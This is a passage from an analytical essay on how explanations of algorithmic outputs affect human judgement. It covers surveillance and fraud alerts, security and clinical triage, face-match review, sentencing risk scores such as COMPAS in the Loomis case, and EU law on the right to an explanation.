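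Some defenders also appeal to consent, arguing that patients can't properly agree to a treatment if nobody can tell them why the system recommended it. Patients need to know the reasons for a treatment, its risks and the alternatives. It is less clear that they need an account of the model's computation, since doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism they only partly understood. A patient deciding about surgery might learn more from being told that software contributed to the recommendation, how often validation studies found it wrong for people like her, and whether her doctor would have recommended the operation without it.

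## What should an explanation do for someone who must judge a surveillance alert?

A surveillance system checks everything it monitors and, when something resembles its target, raises an alert for a person to judge. Cameras compare the faces in a crowd with a watchlist, payment software scores every card purchase, network monitors look for intruders, and ward systems look for patients who are getting worse. A radiologist, by contrast, usually reads a scan because somebody has a reason to examine that patient.

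The targets are rare, so most alerts can be false even when the system is accurate. Alerts are also numerous. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 a day, of which analysts ignore 62%, for a security operations centre, the team that guards an organisation's network.

Mistakes also often stay hidden. If an operator dismisses a true face match, the wanted person walks on and nobody finds out. In payment fraud, the mistake that tends to stay hidden is blocking an honest purchase. Cardholders dispute the fraudulent charges an analyst lets through, but a customer whose purchase she wrongly blocks may shop elsewhere without complaining.

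### Counting the people stopped

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system flags 90% of the people on the list and 0.1% of everyone else, which gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. An operator accepts 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, and officers stop the people whose alerts she accepts. The police then add a persuasive explanation to each alert, and her acceptance rates rise to 95% for true alerts and 40% for false ones.

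| | Without explanation | With persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people stopped | 8.1 | 8.55 |
| Other people stopped | 20 | 40 |
| Share of those stopped who are wanted | 29% | 18% |
| Alerts judged correctly | 81% | 63% |

With the explanation, about 0.5 more wanted people and 20 more innocent people are stopped, or 44 innocent people for each additional wanted person. This is worthwhile only if missing a wanted person is at least 44 times as bad as stopping an innocent one.

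Signal detection theory separates an operator's ability to tell true alerts from false ones from her general readiness to accept them. If h is the share of true alerts she accepts and f the share of false ones, her discrimination is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.90. The operator has become slightly worse at telling the alerts apart and much readier to say yes. An explanation that left h at 90% and cut f to 10% would raise d′ to 2.56, and officers would stop the same 8 targets but only 10 other people.

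Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. An operator who dismissed every alert would be right 92% of the time but would never stop anyone on the list. Evaluators therefore have to report h and f separately, along with the time per alert and the harm to people wrongly stopped. Twenty extra seconds of reading per alert would add 36 minutes over 109 alerts, and a person in a crowd may be gone before the operator finishes reading.

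In this example, an explanation should mainly help the operator dismiss false alerts. Officers could then stop up to 20 fewer innocent people, whereas they would stop less than one more wanted person even if she accepted every true alert. An explanation can't help her find the target that the camera missed, because no alert appears for him.

Police records would show the 20 or 40 mistaken stops, because officers check identities, but would not show the targets she let go. To estimate how many she missed, the police could add volunteers to the watchlist and have them walk past the camera. They could also ask a second examiner to recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts without time pressure.

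### Two experiments on payment fraud

The best measured evidence comes from an online retailer. Its software automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, so analysts mostly see the cases in between, where the model's predictions are least certain. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts judge such purchases from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and then with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

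Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, and added two placebo explanations, which listed random or irrelevant features. They also measured lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that missing a fraud costs the merchant three times the value of the purchase, and that blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way or never come back.

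| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
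| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 experiment, the score seemed to make analysts faster but no more accurate than a coin toss, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations only slowed them down. The higher rate of fraud in 2021 probably explains much of the difference. When analysts saw the score, they approved about four in five purchases in both experiments. Approving that many reduces accuracy only a little when 15% of purchases are fraudulent, as in 2022, but a great deal when half are, as in 2021.

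Neither experiment showed that explanations improved decisions. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain from explanations over the score alone was not significant in the first experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues later credited that experiment with a significant gain from explanations, which makes the two experiments seem to disagree more than they do.

The choice of measure could still have changed which method the retailer bought. In 2022 LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, though neither differed significantly from the result with the score alone. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have picked LIME. A buyer who asked the analysts might have too, because they were sure of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone. They escalated about as many cases with either.

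Three analysts are too few to support a firm conclusion. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. And with only about 75 frauds in each condition, the experiment could have missed a serious harm. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. That drop could be due to chance, but it matters because missed frauds are expensive.

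In interviews afterwards, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions. They also wanted the screen to display the relevant data prominently so that they didn't have to search the whole transaction for it.

Reports from systems in live use are harder to interpret. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month in which three analysts used software that detects money mules (people whose accounts move stolen money) and explains each alert in prose. The share of alerts worth investigating rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%. The analysts reported that the explanations made triage easier and pointed out warning signs they didn't normally monitor. But the new software also chose different alerts, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the explanations. If the analysts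 themselves judged which alerts were worth investigating, persuasive explanations could also have inflated the figure.

### Finding the cause of a network alarm

Many false alarms in network security have an innocent cause that isn't in the monitor's data. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a company's own server set off 15 alerts for suspicious activity by running a scheduled scan of the company's network for weaknesses. An attacker looking for a way in might have done much the same, and a feature attribution that pointed to the number of connections would look the same in both cases. An analyst could tell them apart by checking the asset database, which listed the server as a scanner.

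In the study, 12 full-time analysts at a European operations centre judged whether the alarms in six real cases from that centre were true and explained why. The analysts' decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their reasons identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would give the right reason. Some analysts complained of missing information, although they had all the necessary tools.

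A right decision made for the wrong reason may do no immediate harm, but an analyst who doesn't know that a scheduled scan caused the alarm can't write a rule to suppress it next time or justify her decision to a customer. The study identifies this need to know the cause, but it didn't test whether software explanations would meet it.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a tool that directs people to the features most relevant to an alert. Participants classified 65.4% of alerts correctly on their own and 86.5% with one round of guidance. Accuracy rose most on false alarms, from 0% to 53.8%, which is the kind of gain the face-recognition operator needs.

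However, this finding rests on very small numbers. The published percentages and test statistics are consistent with 13 participants each judging one alert of each kind. If so, the result on false alarms comes from seven people recognising one alert. In another condition, the guidance came in several rounds and accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Participants thought they were seeing two versions of the tool, one with all the features and one with only the most relevant. They reviewed the evidence again, and some followed the tool while others trusted their own reading.

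Other studies of security analysts mostly record opinions. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in operations centres and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants said they would accept output from a less accurate system if its explanations were relevant and backed by evidence. The researchers treat this as support for richer explanations, adjusted to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. It could equally be a warning, because analysts who accept more from a worse system when it explains itself well are behaving like the operator with the persuasive explanation. The researchers didn't measure decisions, so we can't tell from this study which reading is right.

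Analysts in different jobs have different amounts of time. The researchers propose giving someone who sorts incoming alerts a short summary and a suggested action, while letting a specialist who is investigating an attack open the technical details. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) suggests counting how often people change their first judgement after reading an explanation as one way to test such designs. Changes for the better and for the worse need separate counts, as with weight of advice.

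### Alerts on a hospital ward

Accepting an alert on a ward usually means going to look at the patient. An unnecessary visit takes a nurse a few minutes, while a missed deterioration can be fatal, so 44 extra visits might be worthwhile to catch one more patient in time. For the online merchant, a missed fraud costs only 3.75 times as much as blocking an honest purchase of the same value, so blocking 44 more honest purchases to stop one more fraud would lose far more money than it saved.

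Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind an alert. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did.

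The disagreement didn't worry most of the clinicians, because they would have examined the patient anyway. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The security analysts told Rastogi and colleagues nearly the opposite. Perhaps the two groups differ because a clinician can check an alert at the bedside, whereas a security analyst may have little evidence beyond what is on her screen.

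Ten of the clinicians wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. Being told that a patient had been in hospital for a long time added little, since they already knew that long stays are risky. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. One junior doctor worried that clinical teams would use output "in black and white" as a bargaining chip, and that it would always outweigh somebody's intuition.

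These findings come from interviews, and every alert in the scenarios was correct. We therefore don't know whether the clinicians would have spotted a false alarm that came with a plausible explanation or gone to the wrong bed. They said that too many false alarms would destroy their trust in the system. That limits the tradeoff described above, because a nurse may ignore the next alert after 44 unnecessary visits.

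### Judging a face match

The face-recognition operator must decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (2020) reports that human participants performed, on average, as well as someone who accepts 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones. The operator in the hypothetical accepts 20% of false ones, but her task is harder because the algorithm has already selected the closest lookalikes from a large crowd.

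Professionals find this hard too. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), White and colleagues gave examiners the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of over a million, and the examiners were right about 70% of the time. Heyer and colleagues compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates and found that longer lists led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones. In the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, the list had 243 images, and the examiner chose the image the algorithm had ranked ninth.

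The software also affects how well people catch its mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) links reviewers' detection of false matches to the algorithm and its security configuration. A police force that changes either should therefore retest its reviewers.

An alert also gives the operator the system's answer. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) describes experiments in which Fysh and Bindemann put identity labels on the screen. Correct labels made people more accurate, and misleading ones led to more errors. Howard and colleagues found that an earlier identity decision changed the standard volunteers used to judge a pair of faces.

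A heatmap might well make this worse. If the system flags an innocent man because his eyes and jaw resemble a wanted man's, a faithful heatmap will highlight them, and the operator will see a real resemblance. She is more likely to need evidence against the match, such as a differently shaped ear, a blurred image or a ten-year-old watchlist photograph. She should also know how often alerts with this score are wrong. This follows Miller's proposal to show evidence on both sides, but operators would have to try it on real false matches before anyone could recommend it.

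Another option is to combine the operator's judgement with the system's, which requires no explanation. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) combined people's and machines' judgements of the same faces, and the combinations were substantially more accurate than people working alone. For live alerts, the operator could rate the two photographs before seeing the system's score. The paper also recommends choosing the most skilled people and machines, since forensic examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, outperform novices. Recruiting better operators may therefore help more than redesigning their screens. But the improvement over people alone doesn't establish that a combination is more accurate than the machine alone, and the test used photographs, whereas a person who triggers a live alert may walk away before the operator has decided.

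### What police and intelligence analysts need

*Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025) describes what different people need from explanations, from the perspective of Europol, the EU's police agency. As with the welfare agency's tool, these needs range from finding faults in the model to challenging a decision. In one example, a heatmap helps show why a model mistook a banana for a handgun.

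Zocholl and colleagues' central example is a camera that prompts officers to check someone's identity. A fugitive who knows he is wanted gains little from hearing why they stopped him. Someone who passes unnoticed, wanted or not, is unlikely to ask for an explanation. An innocent person whom officers stop by mistake has the most to gain from one. The researchers conclude that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations.

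That conclusion depends on how rare the targets are. The system in the hypothetical wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, yet about 100 of its 109 alerts are false. The example leaves out the operator, who doesn't know which alerts are false and so needs help with all of them. It also doesn't cover someone who is correctly matched but shouldn't be on the watchlist. He needs to know why his name is there, and an explanation of the face match won't include that. Whatever the law requires, someone who is wrongly matched should learn which photograph the system matched her with and that an officer agreed with the match, so that she can point out the mistake and ask the police to correct their records.

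The Europol team recommends giving officers short explanations in ordinary language with a single number, and testing whether officers interpret them correctly. They cite work by Selten and colleagues in which people often rejected explanations that contradicted their assumptions, even when the explanations were right. In surveillance, an officer who is already suspicious could therefore be least influenced by the most useful explanation, one that reveals a false match. The team argues that avoiding explanations is riskier than using and improving them, but offers no experiment to support this. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter on police reliance on AI, is more cautious and points to the limits of both general laboratory studies and studies of particular applications.

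Intelligence analysts often have more time than camera operators but a vaguer target. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021) offers guidelines for these analysts. It was written at CREST, a British research centre on security threats that is partly funded by the UK's intelligence agencies. The paper treats explanation as a process in which two parties come to agree on which features matter and how much. The parties need to notice that certain features occur together, but they also need a belief about why this happens and a policy for acting on that belief.

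Suppose software groups three phones because they were often in the same places. Before an analyst can justify watching the owners, she needs to know why the phones were together. The owners might be conspiring, or they might ride the same bus. Whether an explanation helps her depends on what she already knows, so a list of features that satisfies an expert on the region may mislead a newcomer.

CREST's *AI and System Developers* recommends letting people evaluate a model by asking "what if" questions. The analyst could ask whether the software would still group the phones if it ignored the morning commute. CREST's *AI and senior managers* tells managers to be careful about how much they trust a system that finds needles in haystacks. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell a manager how many false alerts to expect, which she needs to know to decide how many analysts to hire.

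### Do explanations help offenders evade detection?

The welfare agency's worry that cheats could learn from explanations what to change also applies to surveillance alerts. Zocholl and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the risks of explaining, but don't estimate how large that risk is. It depends mainly on who receives the explanation. Offenders can learn the reasons shown on an operator's screen only through a leak or a corrupt insider, so fear of evasion is a weak argument for withholding those reasons from the operator.

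The risk that explanations will help people evade detection is a stronger argument against telling every customer why the software rejected a payment than against explaining face recognition matches. A thief with stolen card numbers can already find out by trial and error which purchases go through. If each refusal came with a counterfactual explanation, such as that a smaller order would have succeeded, he would need far fewer trials. An explanation of a face recognition match is less useful for evasion, because a wanted man already knows that he could cover his face, and learning which photograph matched him doesn't make his face easier to change.

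If disclosure let one more of the ten people on the watchlist evade the camera, the police would lose more targets than any explanation of the alerts could win back. But under secrecy, a customer who never learns that an old address keeps triggering refusals can't correct it, and the merchant keeps losing her business. The compromise suggested for the welfare claimant, to disclose the facts but not the weights, seems reasonable here too.

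An agency could measure the risk before deciding. It could ask two groups of testers to get past the system, give only one group the explanation that a member of the public would receive, and compare how many in each group succeed.

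## What must an explanation do in a legal judgement?

A court must justify how it treats an offender on grounds that the law accepts, but an explanation of a risk score only gives the causes of the score. If a 19-year-old burglar scores high mainly because of his age, a faithful feature attribution ranks age first. Youth is a poor ground for a longer sentence, however, because courts often consider young offenders less blameworthy. The attribution can therefore be accurate about the model without justifying a longer sentence.

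Judges seem to act on this difference. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied sentencing for serious crimes in Virginia after the state began giving judges risk scores. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. A researcher who checked each sentence against later arrests would count this leniency as a mistake.

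An unfaithful explanation is no better, because it would mislead the judge about what the score is based on, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. An explanation for a court must therefore be faithful, and the judge must then decide whether she may use what it reveals.

### Four criteria

Courts give reasons to make sure that they apply the law, hear objections and treat like cases alike, and so that higher courts can check the result. Each aim implies a criterion for explanations.

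| Criterion | What the explanation should allow | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legally relevant grounds | The judge can see what the score depends on and disregard what she may not use | A heading such as "social environment" hides the defendant's postcode |
| Contestability | The defendant can find a wrong or improper ground and dispute it | He sees only the score |
| Consistency | People with the same record get the same score for the same reasons | LIME's random sampling gives two identical defendants different reasons |
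| Usefulness on appeal | A higher court can later work out what part the score played | The company has updated the software and kept no old version |

None of these criteria requires a correct prediction. An appeal court can overturn a sentence imposed on improper grounds, even if the defendant would have reoffended.

### What Eric Loomis could not see

The best-known case on risk scores is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. It rated his risk of offending before trial, of reoffending and of violence on a scale from one to ten, and all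 three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

Loomis could see his scores and his answers to 21 questions, including that the police had arrested him 12 times before. He couldn't see how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into a score, because its maker, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. An expert witness said that even the court didn't know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men.

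The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of the scores. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and use other information to argue that the scores were wrong, and that he and the judge had the same report. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including one that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

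Checking the answers is less useful than the court assumed. The law scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a very good record, after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer in his assessment but couldn't show that correcting it would matter, because he didn't know its weight. A defendant needs to see the inputs to find an error and have at least some idea of the weights to persuade anyone that it matters.

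The requirement to name other factors has a weakness too. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the higher court accepted this. The claim may be true, but nobody can check it for a single case, and people are often unaware of what influenced them. A judge can list good grounds after a score has already tipped the decision, which makes the judge's explanation plausible but not faithful.

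The judge also said that the score reinforced the other evidence. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. Part of the apparent support therefore came from counting the same history twice. An explanation could have helped by showing how much of the score came from facts already in the file.

*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. There is a strong case against the procedure, though a weaker one against the sentence itself, since his own lawyer said he wouldn't have challenged it if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe about the tool, although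 she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get". She wanted judges who consider such a score to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, so that an appeal court would have something to review.

### Should courts use only interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining a model like COMPAS is the wrong remedy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. Her "black boxes" include secret models as well as those too complicated to follow.

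She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of convictions, developers can usually find an interpretable model that does about as well as a black box. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists.

Her main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

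- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) similarly found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time in Broward County, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

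A defendant who knows the rules can work out whether removing one mistaken entry might change the result, which Rodríguez had no way to do. It might for someone with four prior offences, but it wouldn't for someone with twelve.

Matching COMPAS is a low standard, though, because a model that is wrong about a third of the time may be a poor basis for sentencing, however clear it is. The evidence also comes from a single county. Northpointe replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk score uses only six inputs, and that the other questions assess a person's needs. If so, COMPAS may be fairly simple already, and the comparison is weak evidence on whether simple models can replace complex ones. But the reply supports Rudin's case against secrecy, because a company could easily publish a model with six inputs.

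Another objection is that people may use a clear model badly. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on flat prices, people who saw the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. This is a good reason not to expect a busy judge to catch errors just because she can see the rules. It applies less to a defence lawyer, who has one client, a strong motive to find a mistake, and time to look for it.

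Interpretable models don't settle whether a ground is acceptable either. The first CORELS rule treats men and women of the same age differently. In Wisconsin, defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender, although the court in Loomis's case accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. The rules also predict arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. With an interpretable model, both sides can argue about these points without first having to guess what the software does.

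Rudin's proposal is therefore convincing for risk scores based on a short criminal record. It is less helpful where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the best black box, as may happen with images or long documents. A court would then have to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies accepting reasons that it can't fully check.

### How people use risk scores

Few experiments have tested explanations of risk scores, and most of those used lay people. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had crowd workers predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Some saw only the defendant's details, and others also saw a risk assessment in one of several forms. One form showed which facts had made the prediction notably higher or lower. In every condition, including the one with explanations,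 people couldn't tell how accurate their own predictions or the tool's were. They didn't rely on the tool more when it was more accurate, and they showed bias in how they responded to it.

Better predictions may not lead to better legal decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 lay people make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the bail task, seeing a risk score made people react more strongly to differences in risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. By law, a judge must also consider the defendant's liberty and the presumption of innocence. A score could lead her to give these less weight without anyone noticing, and an explanation that lists only risk factors might strengthen the effect.

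*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested four kinds of explanation on about 160 crowd workers, who each saw one kind and then judged the fairness of a model trained on the COMPAS data. Some kinds were better at revealing that the whole model was unfair, and others at revealing that it had treated a particular person unfairly. But the workers judged fairness by their own standards, which may differ from the law's.

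*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare trial with a real judge, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of some 1,900 cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. The tool made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. It may have made decisions milder for women and harsher for men with high scores, but the researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive. A later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues), found that the tool's recommendations didn't make the judge's bail decisions more accurate.

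In the Dane County trial, the judge got either an interpretable score or no score, so the trial didn't test explanations. It does show that an interpretable score won't necessarily change a judge's decisions. Its design could also be used to check claims like the one Loomis's judge made. If a court withholds the score at random in many cases and the sentences are the same with and without it, the score probably has no influence that the judge's stated reasons leave out.

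### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In Europe, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she has the right to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

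It was unclear for years what this phrase required, until the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. It did not explain why the phone company had received the opposite impression.

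An expert for the Viennese court thought the firm should give the woman it had scored the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the customer has a right to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The firm must explain the system even if it is complex.

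The ruling comes close to specifying the topic, person and goal that Buchholz asks for. The explanation is about how the firm used the customer's data, it is for that customer, and its main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation that only sounds right isn't enough.

The ruling is less clear about how the customer could tell whether an explanation is faithful. The Viennese court had warned that the right would be worthless if firms could give false information. Another part of Article 15 lets her check that her personal data are correct, but this doesn't tell her whether the firm used them as it claims. To find that out, she will probably need an authority or a court to inspect the system.

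The Court of Justice's ruling on trade secrets makes this easier. If a firm believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that Austria can't apply a law that, as a rule, denies people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. By contrast, neither Loomis nor the judges in his case saw how COMPAS worked. But a European defendant couldn't rely directly on the Court of Justice's ruling, because a separate EU directive covers personal data in criminal proceedings.

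The biggest gap in Article 22 for decision support is that it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If a caseworker really does weigh each fraud score against other evidence, the decision isn't solely automated. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, narrowed this gap. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a score can itself count as the decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with a person. To tell whether a caseworker relies on a score that strongly, we would need evidence of how often she departs from it, which an agency's records could supply.

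### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It classes most systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III as high-risk. These uses include credit scoring, access to public benefits and assistance to judges. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.

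Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, and needs the provider's instructions under Article 13 to do so. Because the explanation must cover the decision as well as the system's role, Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons. An agency that sent a claimant only a feature attribution for her fraud score would leave out why the caseworker acted on the score.

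The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The table shows how this law affects systems used for the purposes in Annex III.

| Provision | Who must act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Mainly the provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
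| Article 86, explanation to the person affected | Organisation using the system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The text that the Council of the European Union (2026) prepared for signature changes the starting date only for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13 and 14. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86, which is in a later chapter and contains the right to an explanation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 hasn't changed. Legally, the right to an explanation therefore already applies.

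It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed. Organisations may also lack the instructions they need to write an explanation, since providers don't have to supply them until December 2027. Under a transitional rule in the Council's text, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when the delayed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the rule could exempt an existing fraud tool from Article 86 for years.

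A claimant's lawyer could reply that lawmakers chose which sections to delay and did not include Article 86, so they must have meant it to take effect. This argument is reasonable, but so is an agency's answer to it, and only a court can settle the matter. Until then, people are in a stronger position when software alone decides their case, because the GDPR gives them a firmer right, than when a caseworker decides with the help of software.

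### Counterfactuals as a way to contest a decision

The Court of Justice suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome in future. In one of their examples, a model predicted law students' grades, and some of the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race. This revealed that the model depended on race, which can support a challenge. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race made no difference.

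The main difficulty is that many counterfactuals can be true of one decision. Suppose a bail score gives one point to anyone under 23, one for each missed court date and one for a pending charge, and recommends detention at four points. A man of 22 with two missed dates and a pending charge scores exactly four. Three statements are then true:

- He would have scored below four if he had been 23.
- He would have scored below four if he had missed only one court date.
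- He would have scored below four if he had no pending charge.

Suppose the court had postponed one of the two hearings, so that he missed only one. He would find the error from the second statement. The first is just as accurate and changes just as little, but it would leave him thinking he had been unlucky with his birthday.

More inputs allow far more alternatives. If each of the 21 answers in Loomis's report could take only two values, there would be 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million, other possible records. The organisation whose decision is in question usually chooses which to mention, an objection that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raise in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). An organisation that wanted to avoid appeals could pick a true counterfactual that gives no grounds for appeal.

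Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the organisation still chooses which ones to give. For the bail score, it would be simpler to give the man the whole calculation, with each fact and its points. For a system that is too complex or secret for this, a notice could combine the kind of list that would have helped Anne, the loan applicant, with a counterfactual for each fact that, if different, would have changed the result by itself.

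A counterfactual doesn't justify the decision either. "You would have been released if you had been 23" is true of the score, but a judge who gave it as her reason would invite an appeal. A counterfactual also helps a person change the next outcome only while the same model is in use, and the organisation may have replaced it before he applies again.

### Testing explanations when no answer is correct

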